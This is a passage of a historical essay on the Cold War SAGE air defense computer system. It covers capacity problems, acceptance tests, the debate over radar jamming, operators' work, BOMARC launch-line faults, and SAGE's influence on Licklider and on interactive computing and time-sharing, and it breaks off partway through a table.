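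With the Bath radar, Lincoln tried to reduce clutter by using a longer wavelength, which weakened echoes from rain and birds. The radar had an antenna 120 feet wide and began operating in October 1955. Car ignitions on the nearby coast road, the altimeters of passing military aircraft and Lincoln's own experimental airborne radars all jammed it. The engineers cured the radar interference by fitting a transmitter tube they could tune to another frequency. In April 1956 the screen filled with what looked like fast-moving storms, always toward magnetic north, which turned out to be echoes from the northern lights. No filter could remove them, so staff had to mask that part of the picture whenever the echoes appeared.

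### A quarter of the specified capacity

In 1956 Lincoln Laboratory told the Air Force that the AN/FSQ-7, as IBM was building it, would not meet its specification. According to McMullen, it could handle 100 simultaneous tracks, but 400 were required. Elsewhere McMullen gives 100 as the required number, which is probably a slip. One hundred tracks was no more than Michigan had offered for a single radar station, and a SAGE sector covered far more territory.

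The problem was the small core memory, which forced the computer to spend much of its time moving routines between core and the drums. At 75,000 operations a second, it could perform only about 1.1 million operations in a 15-second frame, or roughly 2,800 for each of 400 tracks. Those operations had to cover displays and interceptions as well as tracking.

Lincoln's remedy was a memory eight times as large, enough to hold about seven-eighths of the program if it held no data. The Air Force authorized IBM to begin work on it in October 1956. The plan was to put it in the fifteenth computer, at McChord Air Force Base in Washington State, and to refit the earlier machines afterward, so the first crews in the New York Sector probably worked with the smaller memory. In a recollection on Thelen's web page *IBM SAGE*, Roger Lewis said that each refit kept an IBM team working three extended shifts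 a day, seven days a week, for six weeks.

In *Stories about SAGE*, a collection of veterans' recollections, former console operator Chris McWilliams says that the program took longer to complete each cycle as data accumulated. Once a cycle reached 15 seconds, the system began to discard data. Crews prevented this by admitting only the data they needed for the task at hand. This evidently restored some of the slack that Volmar found in the manual system, but it could also exclude an aircraft.

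### The late program and the decision not to wait

The master computer program was also late. Lincoln had promised it for August 24, 1956, but in June of that year moved the date to July 1, 1957. The programmers then had to test it at the Experimental Subsector before anyone could use it at McGuire, so the opening of the first sector slipped from July 1957 to July 1958.

These delays revived an argument about whether to test SAGE before buying all of it. In late 1954, some of ADC's staff had suggested finishing the first five direction centers and one combat center and testing them for a reasonable period. ADC decided that the schedule left no time for this. In August 1956, Air Force headquarters asked for a slower schedule, with IBM building computers at a minimum rate until the first group of centers was working at full capacity. Lincoln, IBM and Burroughs preferred the faster schedule,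 but Western Electric, which had to make the parts of the system work together, preferred the slower one.

General Partridge insisted on getting SAGE running as soon as possible "with whatever capacity it may enjoy". He thought that even a degraded SAGE would be a vast improvement on the manual system. He may have been right, but McMullen reports no trial that compared the two. Headquarters first accepted the faster schedule and then, in January 1957, settled on a compromise that delayed completion by six months. When congressmen asked that spring about published reports that SAGE was sluggish and inadequate, most of the Air Force's witnesses replied only that the National Security Council had ordered an automated system and the Air Force had to build the best one it could.

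### Acceptance tests

Each sector went through its own trial before the Air Force accepted it. At McGuire, the equipment, the program and the operating procedures were all new. James Wong, the RAND programmer who led a team there, said in a lecture published by The Computer Museum History Center that nobody knew whether all three could be tested together. His organization sent 70 programmers. The second site needed 40 and later ones about 15, which suggests that installation had become more routine.

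Western Electric ran the acceptance tests. Robert Martina, one of its test directors, wrote in *Stories about SAGE* that testing a sector took nine months and a team of about 50 people. Half of them worked at the direction center and half at the radar and interceptor bases. They ran up to 12 interception missions a day and added simulated aircraft to the live radar data, which let them load the computer with more traffic than the Air Force could easily fly. Martina does not mention jamming.

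Live missions exposed faults that a simulation could have missed. A pilot who flew F-102 interceptors from Richards-Gebaur Air Force Base in Missouri recalled swerving back and forth during one early test as he followed the steering dot in the cockpit. The pilot, the controller and several programmers reviewed the flight and found that the early guidance program didn't allow for turning room. The fighter was overshooting each turn by six to eight miles, and every correction caused another overshoot. The first version of the data link was so unreliable that the Air Force abandoned it after several years. Its replacement worked well enough that pilots and controllers almost stopped talking to each other.

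In an exercise without aircraft, someone at a console found an odd fault when he ordered a BOMARC missile to return to base, as if it were a fighter, to see what would happen. The simulated missile turned around and flew back. By the pilot's account, the programmers then disabled that command for BOMARC.

### Sky Shield and other large exercises

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters, ran three continental exercises called Sky Shield in 1960, 1961 and 1962. American bombers attacked the defenses, and British Vulcan bombers joined them in 1961. For safety, the two governments grounded civilian aircraft during the exercises (for 12 hours in 1961), but this removed the airliners that made identification hard.

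Smaller exercises could be even easier for the defenders. Gary Odle, a weapons controller at the Duluth center in the 1970s, complained in *Stories about SAGE* that in the exercises he called Snowtime, the attacking bombers always came in high and slow through the middle of the radar coverage. The crews scored "kills" on about 99 percent of the bombers and their commanders praised them, but Odle thought the exercises were a sham. Joe Romito, who served with an Army missile brigade in San Francisco from 1968 to 1970, objected that Snowtime was mainly a test of the Army's Nike missiles and that its bombers jammed as hard as they could. He remembered the Nike units stopping at most a third of the attackers.

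The two men served in different decades and different services, so both may be right about what they saw. The gap between 99 percent and a third still shows that a score means little unless we know what the attackers were told to do, because an exercise tested SAGE only if the bombers tried to get through.

### How jamming could defeat automatic tracking

If a bomber transmits continuous noise on a radar's frequency, the receiver picks up a signal at every distance and has no single echo to time, so the screen shows a bright line, called a strobe, that points toward the bomber but doesn't show how far away it is. Bombers could also drop chaff, clouds of reflective strips that produce radar echoes of their own.

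Les Earnest, who worked on SAGE from 1956 to 1960, argued in articles reprinted in *Stories about SAGE* that noise jamming would have disabled the tracking programs. The programs compared the position of each radar return with a predicted position, which they couldn't do for a signal that gave no distance. Earnest added that the bearing would also be imprecise. The radar beams were about 1.5 degrees wide, or nearly four miles across at 150 nautical miles, while the program's smaller search circle had a radius of one mile.

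Earnest also expected jamming to swamp the computer with data, as he told the journalist Paul Jay in an interview published in *Big Tech, Reality Asserts Itself* (Jay, 2018). Ed Thelen, who had served at a Nike missile site, worked out an example in which the AN/FST-2 divides the radar's range into 100 steps. One steady jammer fills them all, so the machine reports 100 aircraft in a line. The telephone link could carry 50 reports a second, or 750 in one 15-second turn of the antenna. Eight jammers in different directions would exceed that. Because the AN/FST-2 erased reports that waited too long, it would lose some reports of real aircraft along with the false ones.

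This example assumes that the radar passed the noise on unaltered. John Wright, a countermeasures officer at two SAGE centers in the 1960s, explains in *Jamming comments* (Wright, 2015) that the radars had to keep their rate of false alarms constant to avoid overloading the computer. Special receivers helped by limiting strong signals. They would have reduced the number of false aircraft, but they could not always recover an echo buried in the noise. The computer might then have shown no aircraft where the bombers were.

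Another argument concerns the person whom the AN/FST-2 replaced. Thelen's *Effectiveness Controversy* suggests that a trained radar operator could adjust the equipment and pick out real aircraft on a messy screen, whereas a machine that counted echoes could not. Thelen offers this as a guess at what Earnest had in mind, but Earnest's published objections are about lost distances and too much data.

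### The technicians' reply

Thelen put the question to a group of Air Force radar veterans and collected their answers in *Comments on SAGE Jamming Resistance*. Their main point was that SAGE still needed skilled operators. People at the radar sites worked on the signal before the AN/FST-2 converted it into reports. William Mitchell, who did this job, said that a technician first identified the type of jamming and then chose the radar's best defense against it. The aim was to send the direction center a clean picture.

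Ed Elkins, who served on the countermeasures staff at the direction center in Adair, Oregon, from 1963 to 1968, described how the sites worked together. When an exercise began, an anti-jamming operator at each radar joined a conference call with the direction center. The center's countermeasures officer watched how the jamming affected the incoming data and asked the sites to change receivers or frequencies. If jamming saturated one site, its neighbors could often cover the same area. Adair had five radars when Elkins arrived and 13 when he left.

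The newer radars gave these operators more ways to counter jamming. Under its frequency diversity program, the Air Force bought radars that used widely separated frequencies, so that a bomber within range of several had to carry several jammers. Some could also change frequency quickly. A jammer can concentrate its power if the radar's exact frequency is known. If it has to cover the whole 50-megahertz band of one of these radars instead of, say, 2 megahertz, it puts only a twenty-fifth as much power on any one frequency. Ward and Naka note that each new radar came with a special console for a human anti-jamming operator, who needed special skill to use its many features wisely.

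David Casteel, a former maintenance officer for both the radars and the computers, explained that the equipment could combine several of these defenses in different ways. The operators sent the best combination to the AN/FST-2, and the direction center could choose between two versions. A technician could therefore improve the whole picture, but this did not fully restore the old scope reader's job because the machine still determined which spots were aircraft.

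The veterans also admitted weaknesses. Mitchell said that sites occasionally became saturated. Casteel had heard that crews left some of the better features switched off, partly because they were hard to maintain and partly because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which shared the radars, disliked the resulting picture. Gary Wozniak of the FAA denied that anyone had turned them off. Casteel left SAGE in 1964 and said that he never saw how well the equipment handled sophisticated jamming.

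### Who was right

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides knew the system in different years. Earnest's direct experience ended in 1960, while the technicians were mostly describing the 1960s. According to Wright, the best long-range radar in the early system, the AN/FPS-20, had no protection against jamming, which would have blinded it in a real attack. Ward and Naka agree that the standard radars of the early 1950s had little protection. Tests of the frequency-diversity radars began only in 1959, after the first sectors had opened.

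The Air Force had good reason to expect jamming to be a problem. General Mickelsen had warned about it in December 1955. Kuehl's history of Air Force electronic warfare, *The Radar Eye Blinded* (1992), finds that by 1955 Strategic Air Command was redesigning its new B-52 bomber around jamming equipment. Yet Earnest recalled in 1998 that when he asked a Lincoln colleague in his first week what SAGE did about jamming, the colleague answered, "we shut down".

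Earnest told Jay that demonstrations of SAGE always used bombers that did not jam. Paul Edwards wrote that officials had fudged the combat tests to hide the system's flaws. Volmar thinks Edwards's general criticism still holds but says earlier critics inspired it, so it may not be independent confirmation. Neither Earnest nor Edwards identifies a particular test in these accounts. Earnest was well placed to know about the demonstrations of the late 1950s, if those were the ones he meant. But "always" is wrong for SAGE's whole life, since Elkins and Wright both took part in exercises with countermeasures.

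In one of these exercises, Big Blast, Wright saw bombers drop chaff north of the Canadian border, and the jet stream caught it. Neither the radars' circuits for rejecting slow-moving echoes nor the masking of clutter could cope, and Wright said the chaff "very nearly shut us down". The Nike results also count against the idea that the system only lacked a skilled operator. Nike crews had people at the radar controls and permission to use nearly all their wartime defenses, but by Romito's account they still missed most of the bombers.

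On this evidence, Earnest was probably right about the first sectors. If Soviet bombers had arrived in 1958 with good jammers, a scope reader would have had little more to work with than the AN/FST-2 did. "Useless" seems too strong for the system by the mid-1960s. Wright, who did not admire it, thought the defenders would have shot down a significant number of bombers, weakening the attack but not stopping it. A firmer answer would need scores from the same raid against the same sector, with the jammers off and then on, and none of these men gives them.

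### People and computer under strain

The flying trials are better evidence that people and computers could work together than that SAGE could defend the continent. Crews and computers completed real interceptions together, and people found faults in the automatic part and worked around them. But the trials could not test whether a direction center would survive a missile attack. They also did not measure how much the officers' judgment added, which would have required repeating a raid with the program making the decisions, as the Illinois engineers did in simulation.

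Jamming put particular strain on the combination because officers at the direction center fought the air battle, while the displays and controls for the electronic battle were at the radar sites. Wright thought communications between the two were poor. After a full course on the new radars, Wright was posted to a direction center, where the best advice was to leave the electronic battle to the sites.

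The direction center later gained one method of its own, passive tracking, which used the jammers' signals to find the bombers. If a jammer produces a strobe on each of two radars, it should be where the strobes cross. But two bombers can produce up to four crossings, two of them false, and 25 bombers could produce 625, 600 of them false. A third radar would rule out many of these, and Wright believed a program could reject others because they would move at implausible speeds. Elkins remembered passive tracking as a last resort.

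Wright also described how a crew dealt with a single false track. One night at Duluth, an unidentified aircraft appeared to be flying south toward a radar that had entered service that day. A sergeant noticed that it was always as far from the radar as an airliner approaching from the northwest, and suspected a reflection. Wright had the site point a height-finding radar at the track, and it found nothing. No other search radar picked it up either. The cause was a metal building near the antenna. The crew worked this out within minutes, on a quiet night with no jamming, but the report still went up to NORAD, and two fighters took off to confirm that no aircraft was there.

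## Testimony and job studies: what the operators did

By February 1963 the first SAGE crews had worked with the computer for nearly five years. That month RAND published a memorandum by its analyst Norman Kristy, *Man in a Large Information Processing System: His Changing Role in SAGE*. According to Volmar, Kristy studied several working sectors, as well as sites that handled maintenance, training, documentation and programming, and interviewed military staff and civilian technicians. Many of them probably knew him already, since RAND's *System Development Division Organization Chart* (1956) lists him as the training program's representative to ADC.

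Kristy asked people about their jobs while they were still doing them, so his study is better evidence than what a veteran remembers 30 years later. But he had also spent years as the link between the crews and the organization that sold them their training.

Volmar discusses the study in his introduction, mainly for what it reveals about SAGE's origins, and does not list the tasks that moved between people and the computer. He quotes Kristy's report that people had often described SAGE as "designed backward". They meant that a new kind of computer needed a use just when air defense needed a better way to process data. Volmar takes this as support for his argument that the Air Force did not start with a clearly defined problem and then choose the computer to solve it.

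The remark is only half right as history, because Valley's committee had decided it needed a fast computer before it found Whirlwind. It is better evidence of how SAGE looked to the people running it. If they thought the system had grown up around its computer, they may well have seen their jobs as whatever the computer could not do.

### Jobs that changed

Cold War Radar's *People under SAGE*, a Canadian online exhibit, describes how the number of Fighter Control Operators fell from the early 1960s, when their trade became Air Defence Technician. Some trades disappeared, while maintenance technicians became more important because they had more equipment to look after. The exhibit concludes that operations changed little except that many became automatic. It gives no staff numbers, so it cannot be used to test Forrester's forecast of large savings in labor.

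In 1966 the Air Force also took on maintenance of the computer program. It had its programming contractor, the System Development Corporation (SDC), train officers and sergeants to do the work, so the people who could repair the program now belonged to the same service as the crews who used it. 26 NORAD Region reports that the trainees quickly learned to do routine maintenance at all the direction and combat centers. Its staff then trained to test and accept new versions as well. The manual calls the first results "highly successful", although the unit that wrote it owed its existence to the change.

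Relations between the technical trades had been worse when the first center was being installed. James Wong, who led programmers at McGuire in 1957, recalled in the lecture published by The Computer Museum History Center that programmers blamed every fault on the hardware and the hardware engineers blamed the software. IBM paid its engineers for solving hardware problems, usually $50 or $100 but sometimes thousands of dollars. After one engineer won $15,000, others asked the programmers to help isolate faults and offered to share the awards. Wong said the two groups kept blaming each other, but in a friendly way.

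Wong also confirmed a story that an audience member had heard from another SDC employee. The programmers kept a Polaroid camera in front of the computer's control panel, and when the system crashed, they photographed the lights to see what the machine had been doing.

### Fifty thousand switch actions

The most detailed record of what operators did at their consoles came from a test of the computer. In about 1961 SDC staff measured "frame time", the time the computer took to complete its cycle of programs, during live tests involving several air divisions. *Chronicles as a Regenerative Recording, System Testing, and Analysis Concept for SAGE* (Sackman 1963) describes the recording program they used at nine direction centers.

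SAGE's usual operational recordings mainly kept the history of tracks and weapons. If something unexpected happened in an exercise such as Sky Shield, the evidence could be lost. Chronicles instead saved nearly everything that entered the computer, including radar data, punched cards, messages from other centers and every switch an operator used. Engineers could later feed the recording back into the computer to rerun the battle.

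The tests produced about 50,000 switch actions. The air battle in one sector involved more than 6,000, or about 120 per console if they were spread evenly over the 50 display consoles that Les Earnest remembered. The rate of work can't be calculated because Sackman does not give the length of the battle, but the total does show that the crew had plenty to do.

Sackman's colleagues also replayed the Duluth recording to collect the alarms the computer had raised when operators took incorrect actions. Sackman's description of the study gives no error rate. A low rate would have shown only that operators pressed buttons the program accepted, because an officer could misidentify an aircraft without breaking any of the console's rules.

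Sackman found the handling of switches "especially critical", and SDC began comparing the existing method with two experimental ones. It mainly measured how quickly the computer changed the display after an operator's request. SAGE's designers had considered a delay of several seconds acceptable, but after five years of operation people were still trying to shorten it.

Changes to the program could also alter what a switch did. When SDC replayed a battle recorded under one version of the program, Model 8, through the next version, Model 9, the same button presses produced more alarms, and the tracking of interceptors worsened. Programmers had to correct for differences in how the two versions interpreted switches, though errors in the new program were also partly responsible. An operator at a working center could have noticed an alarm and tried something else, but the recording only repeated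 the button presses made for the old version.

### Busy and quiet shifts

These measurements help check Chris McWilliams's recollection that crews limited the incoming data to keep the computer's cycle under 15 seconds. Wong independently described a control program built around a 15-second frame, and SDC is unlikely to have tested frame time at nine centers if it had never been a concern. Sackman also reports that the usual operational recording in the Chicago sector took up to three seconds, or a fifth, of a frame.

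Good evidence supports the claim that heavy traffic could slow the system. McWilliams is the only witness here for the workaround, and he does not say which data the crews left out or who decided. The omission might have been harmless if they dropped a radar that duplicated its neighbor's coverage, but riskier if they reduced the coverage of a whole area.

On most nights, crews had too little to do. In *Stories about SAGE*, McWilliams recalls that they spent many quiet midnight shifts playing Battleship over the center's communications network. Gary Odle, the Duluth weapons controller who thought the exercises were a sham, still enjoyed controlling fighters and compared it to being paid to play video games. In 1951 Fitts and colleagues had warned that people with too little to do become inattentive. Playing Battleship on shift is consistent with that warning, but neither McWilliams nor Odle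 reports that boredom caused a crew to miss an aircraft.

Programmers amused themselves with the displays as well. Earnest remembered that his colleague Ed Fredkin programmed a drawing of a Soviet Bear bomber to fly across the screen. Fredkin had not allowed for coordinates too large for the computer to store, so when the bomber reached the edge, distorted pieces of it drifted back across the picture. Earnest also heard third-hand that someone had written a program showing pictures of women whose clothes the operator could remove with the light gun, but he had never seen it.

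### Reasons to doubt the picture

Some faults in the picture came from incorrect radar locations or bearings rather than from jamming or overload. McWilliams recalled that if the computer did not have a radar site's exact location, one aircraft could produce several returns in different places. An error in a radar's bearing would do the same. At 150 nautical miles, an error of one degree moves a return sideways by about 2.6 miles. The tracking program of 1957 deleted a new track as a probable duplicate only if it was within two miles of an existing one, so an operator might have seen two aircraft where there was one.

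Robert Martina, the Western Electric test director, supports McWilliams on this point. He mentions trips to find the sources of permanent echoes, which his engineers used to align the radars' bearings. A mountain or a building does not move, so the engineers could find a radar's bearing error by comparing the direction it showed with the true one. The two men did different jobs and mention the problem for different reasons, so it is unlikely that one was repeating the other.

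The former F-102 pilot in the same collection described pilots' routine for deciding whether to trust the computer's instructions once the improved data link was in service. On first contact, the pilot reported that he had checked his weapons and oxygen, and the controller acknowledged by voice while sending a standard test message over the data link. If the message came through properly, the pilot began to "follow Dolly", the steering signals from the computer. He next spoke when he was ready to take over the attack himself, using the code word "Judy". The last call reported whether the interception had succeeded.

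The test could reveal a faulty radio link before the pilot relied on it, but not whether the computer was steering him toward the right aircraft. A controller who spoke to him only two or three times had few chances to mention a doubt.

### The BOMARC that stood up by itself

Earnest's group at Lincoln Laboratory had to connect the BOMARC missile to SAGE, which meant following a launch command through equipment that several organizations had designed. *SAGE-BOMARC risks* (Earnest, 1989) describes two dangerous faults the group found in the process.

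One flaw was in the test switch. Boeing had designed the launch controls so that technicians could send a missile simulated commands and check that its electronics responded. While the switch was set to "test", the equipment prevented the missile from rising out of its shelter and firing. One of Earnest's engineers noticed that each missile remained ready to launch after the test. If someone turned the switch back to "operate" without first resetting the missiles one by one, all those tested would immediately rise and launch. Boeing changed the design soon after the group reported the flaw.

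The other fault emerged when Earnest had to get approval for nuclear warheads on the later BOMARCs. He had to persuade a government board that an equipment failure was extremely unlikely to launch a missile on any given day and that one deranged person could not launch one alone. So his team examined the two telephone lines that carried launch commands from the direction center. The lines followed different routes, and a box at the missile site switched to the second if the first failed. If both were dead, the box stayed connected to the second line. Amplifiers then boosted the noise on that line, and the equipment read it as a random string of bits.

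Random noise will eventually imitate any given command, and Earnest, one of the engineers, calculated that it would produce an order to fire one of the missiles after a little over two minutes on average. The time may have been so short because the command was short. At 1,300 bits a second, the usual rate for SAGE's links, two minutes of noise contains 156,000 bits. A particular sequence of 17 bits should turn up roughly once in every 131,000, so Earnest's figure would fit a firing command of about that length.

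The firing command made the missile rise and prepare for launch, but the missile would abort unless its guidance commands also arrived in time. Each additional bit that had to be correct halved the chance that noise would produce these commands. If they required another 30 correct bits, for example, noise would produce them about once in a billion attempts. Earnest's team concluded that the fault could raise a missile but was extremely unlikely to launch it.

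Earnest called the report "Inadvertent erection of the IM-99A", using the official name of the first BOMARC model. About two weeks after it came out, both lines failed at a missile site. A missile rose, started its launch sequence and then aborted, which frightened the staff badly. The Air Force put Earnest in charge of a committee from MIT and the telephone company AT&T to fix the problem. The solution was to disconnect the equipment whenever both lines were bad.

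The two-person rule at the direction center did not protect the far end of the line, because the missile responded to a pattern of bits whether an officer or a broken telephone line had produced it. The backup line and the test switch were both sensible safety features, and the engineers found the danger by asking what happened after each had worked as intended. Their discovery is a good argument for having people review a design, but a weaker one for relying on operators during an emergency, since in Earnest's account an automatic time limit stopped the missile without help from the staff.

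Earnest told the story again at the 1998 lecture, and the two versions agree closely, but they come from the same witness. He placed the incident in Maryland, but the Air Force's operational BOMARC base nearest Washington was at Langley, in southeastern Virginia, so he may have misremembered the location. The technical explanation is detailed and plausible, but only another witness or the site's records could confirm that the missile rose.

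### What the witnesses had at stake

Earnest was less reliable about decisions made before he arrived. He claimed that ADC had put many SAGE centers on Strategic Air Command's bomber bases because these had the best officers' clubs, and that a Soviet attack on the bombers would therefore have destroyed the air defense system as well. But Frank Mertely, who joined the small group planning SAGE at ADC in 1954, wrote in *Stories about SAGE* that the planners' first priority had been to stay away from major targets, and that General Curtis LeMay dispersed his bombers and tankers to some of the bases that had SAGE centers a few years later.

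Mertely was in a better position to know, since Earnest joined Lincoln Laboratory only in 1956. The list of centers also includes small stations that were not bomber bases, such as Topsham, Maine, and Adair, Oregon. But Mertely had his own work to defend. He remembered the first computer going into New Jersey on schedule, but he left the project after about two years, before the late computer program delayed the sector's opening.

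The accounts of SAGE's designers are harder to check against one another because the designers spent years telling the story together. Volmar notes that the historians Kent Redmond and Thomas Smith recalled and interpreted some of the participants' actions for them at a roundtable published in the *Annals of the History of Computing* in 1983. Both historians had written about the project under contract to the Air Force or MITRE. Volmar still values their work as a faithful record of how the engineers thought. Jacobs belonged to the same circle, and the foreword to his memoir presents it as the first inside story of the project.

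The engineers' recollections are therefore a poor guide to how much military users changed the consoles and procedures. The clearest examples of user influence come from particular incidents, such as the F-102 test flight that showed that the guidance program had not allowed for turning room. The pilot complained, and the programmers changed the equations.

Earnest wrote that once he and the other engineers realized the system was unworkable, they had an ethical duty to tell their sponsors. He accused them all, himself included, of helping to keep up the "myth" that it worked because they enjoyed the life that came with the job. His old colleague Phil Bagley agreed that Lincoln and MITRE had no motive to point out the obvious, but was more forgiving. In a letter that Earnest published, Bagley argued that the purpose of such a system was to create the illusion that its sponsor was doing his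 job.

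## Tracing the influence on interactive computing

SAGE has a reputation as the origin of interactive computing, regardless of whether it could have stopped bombers. In interactive computing, a person at a screen or keyboard gets an answer soon enough to decide what to ask next. In the 1950s, most computer users handed in a program on punched cards and collected a printout hours or days later. SAGE operators pressed a button and usually saw the picture change within seconds. Rheingold (1985), in a popular history of computing, writes that the first research on using computers to help people control complex systems came directly from air defense.

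Although SAGE came first, later designers did not necessarily learn from it. They could have drawn on an older source that SAGE had also used, or had the same idea independently.

### Whirlwind, radar and the TX computers

Air defense mainly contributed money to Whirlwind's development as an interactive computer. Forrester's group began Whirlwind as the computer for a flight simulator, which has to respond to a pilot's controls about as quickly as an aircraft would. The group was therefore already trying to build a computer that could respond to a person immediately when George Valley went looking for one. The light gun is also older than the air defense project, if Norman Taylor's date of late 1948 or early 1949 is right.

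Computer screens came from radar. Operators watched aircraft on cathode-ray tubes throughout World War II, and the Royal Navy's display system let operators pick out echoes without a digital computer. Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, had been a Navy radar technician and traced his idea of working at a computer screen to that experience.

Wesley Clark, a Lincoln Laboratory engineer, designed two experimental transistor computers of the later 1950s, the TX-0 and the TX-2, for people to use as they had used Whirlwind, with a display screen. In 2000 he recalled learning this "on-line" style on Whirlwind and on the Memory Test Computer, which Lincoln built to try out Forrester's new memory. The link is therefore documented, although he gave this account more than 40 years later and did not mention the AN/FSQ-7.

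In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recalled that Lincoln gave the TX-0 to MIT when it no longer needed it, and that a group of Lincoln engineers left to found the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's first computer, the PDP-1, followed the design of the TX machines. There is good evidence that the laboratory that designed SAGE influenced the small interactive computers of the 1960s, but through the TX computers rather than through SAGE itself.

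### Sketchpad

Ivan Sutherland, an MIT graduate student, used the TX-2 for Sketchpad, a drawing program he presented in 1963. Sketchpad users created pictures on the screen with a light pen, which worked on the same principle as SAGE's light gun. SAGE operators used the gun to point at a symbol the computer had already drawn, then chose from a fixed set of instructions.

The technique of pointing at a screen clearly came from Whirlwind's engineers. SAGE plausibly helped by making it routine at Lincoln Laboratory. The stronger claim that Sketchpad grew out of SAGE's consoles is unsupported, because Sutherland could have got everything he needed from the TX-2.

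### Licklider at Lincoln Laboratory

Licklider is the most important person in the case for SAGE's influence, because from 1962 he decided which computer research the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) would pay for. He had been a member of Project Charles, which he said needed one psychologist and 20 physicists. He and a young engineer, Herbert Weiss, then set up a group at Lincoln of about half experimental psychologists and half electrical engineers. Its job was to build equipment for presenting information and to make it easy to use. *Extending Interactivity* (2019), an article on a history blog, calls Licklider co-director of radar-display development.

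Licklider's group worked largely on analogue radar images and had almost no direct contact with the engineers developing the digital computer, so its connection to SAGE's consoles was less direct than it might seem. His own interest in digital machines came from his research on hearing. He was modeling the brain on analogue computers and had reached the limit of what they could do. Clark gave him a lecture about digital computers and suggested he spend a couple of hours a day at the TX-2.

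*Extending Interactivity* describes Licklider as immediately enthusiastic about interactive computing. In his own, more restrained account, he told Aspray and Norberg that he "did not get hours on it" and that he came away from Lincoln's computers mainly convinced that he had to have one.

In 1957 Licklider moved to Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, partly so that he could buy a digital computer. The first one disappointed him, taking two and a half days, with many errors, to run a model that his analogue computer solved 30 times a second. In 1959 the firm got the prototype of the PDP-1. Rheingold reports that this was the machine Licklider had in mind when he spoke in 1983 of "a kind of religious conversion". The TX-2 and PDP-1 stories fit together reasonably well, since he could have seen what he wanted in the TX-2 and finally been able to use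 it on the PDP-1. Both stories place the conversion at a research computer rather than a SAGE console.

### "The Truly SAGE System"

Licklider also thought about SAGE as a whole. His typescript "The Truly SAGE System, or, Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking" is dated August 20, 1957, ten months before the first sector opened. He wrote it for a study that the National Academy of Sciences was conducting with the Air Force's research command. The title puns on "sage", meaning wise, and implies that the existing system was not quite wise enough.

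His aim was to improve scientific and technical thinking. He imagined a number of information centers, each with a large digital computer and a very extensive memory, and telecommunication lines between centers in related fields. Several people would use each computer at once. They could talk to it through microphones, write on a flat display with a stylus, enter curves and functions, or type. Licklider also planned for staff he called "impedance matchers", who would help the scientists and engineers operate the equipment. (Electrical engineers match impedances so that power passes well from one circuit to another.)

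"The Truly SAGE System, or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking," which J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1957, proposed a layout much like SAGE's, with large computers in separate buildings, each serving many people at displays and exchanging data with its neighbors. Given the paper's title as well, SAGE's influence is about as well documented as an influence on someone's thinking can be. But SAGE's operators all worked on one air defense procedure, whereas Licklider's scientists would share a computer to work on their own problems.

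In November 1958, J. C. R. Licklider gave the Air Force an oral report on what he now called "man-computer symbiosis" and criticized SAGE by name. He said its planners had conceived of it as very largely automatic and had brought in operators mainly for tasks that proved impractical for the computer. He considered SAGE "too much a matter of men aiding the machine" to serve as a preview of the systems he hoped for.

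### What Licklider published in 1960

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, repeated the criticism in more general terms. In older systems, he wrote, the machine had merely extended a person's arm or eye. In some large computer-centered information and control systems, this relationship had reversed, and the operators mostly performed functions that had proved infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic", in quotation marks, and defined them as "systems that started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal". He thought no existing system, including these, was symbiotic.

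The quotation marks in this passage are a strong hint that he meant SAGE, though he does not name it, and the 1958 report leaves little doubt. He names SAGE only once, later in the paper, this time as a good example. After suggesting that a computer might propose a course of action that matched a person's intuition, he pointed out that SAGE's computers already suggested courses of action. He also praised Lincoln Laboratory's "very sophisticated display and control techniques".

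In another passage, Licklider wrote that laboratory experiments had repeatedly favored operators who coordinated informally around a large shared display over operators at individual consoles whose actions a computer tried to correlate. The second arrangement is essentially that of SAGE, which he did not name. He cited no experiments, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the claim. RAND's crews in Santa Monica had worked around shared boards, but RAND did not compare them with crews at computer consoles.

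If his definition is read as a history of SAGE, it fits the airmen who started and repaired tracks better than it fits the officers. Forrester's early plan for automatic weapons assignment partly supports the claim that SAGE began as a more automatic system. But by the end of 1952 Lincoln Laboratory was deliberately leaving identification and the choice of targets to officers, so describing them as people who filled in where automation had failed is misleading.

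### What he wanted instead

Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve them. In 1957 he tried to record how he spent his working time, with himself as the only subject, which he admitted was an inadequate sample. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, such as by finding information or plotting graphs. In one case he spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

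His other aim was to bring computers into decisions that could not wait. In his military example, a commander formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer, but by then the battle is over.

SAGE had already solved this problem of speed, but only for questions that its programmers had foreseen. An officer could ask where a fighter would meet a bomber because someone had written a routine for it. If he thought of a new kind of question during a raid, he could not put it to the computer, and a new version of the program might take months. Licklider wanted people and computers to control complex situations "without inflexible dependence on predetermined programs". For him, SAGE was a good technical model because it showed that a computer could keep up with events and display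 them to many people, but its purpose was wrong because most of those people were there to support the program.

Licklider did not think the partnership would last forever. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He estimated that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, although he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

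### Two kinds of time-sharing

A large computer was far too expensive to reserve for one person working through a problem, so Licklider proposed dividing its time among many users. Engineers already used the term "time-sharing" in SAGE, but with a different meaning.

SAGE's computer divided its time among the routines of a single air defense program, in an order the programmers had fixed in advance. More than a hundred people shared the computer because the routines read all their switches and drew all their displays, but none of these people could run their own programs.

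In *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983), John McCarthy, a mathematician and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, describes a kind of time sharing in which each user could behave as though he had sole control of a computer. SAGE's programmers wrote their routines to run together, and could test them together before a sector used them. McCarthy's kind of time sharing is harder to build because the operating system has to run programs by people who have never met, and some of the programs will contain mistakes. A program may never finish, so the system must be able to interrupt it and give someone else a turn. A program may also try to write over another user's data, so the system must confine each program to its own part of the memory.

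In *The SDC Time-Sharing System*, Schwartz (1964) lists four properties of time-sharing. He classifies SAGE as on-line but "special-purpose". The other entries in the last column of this table follow from SAGE's design.

| Property | Meaning | Did SAGE have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Several people use the computer at once | Yes |
| Instantaneous | Users get responses within seconds | For urgent requests |
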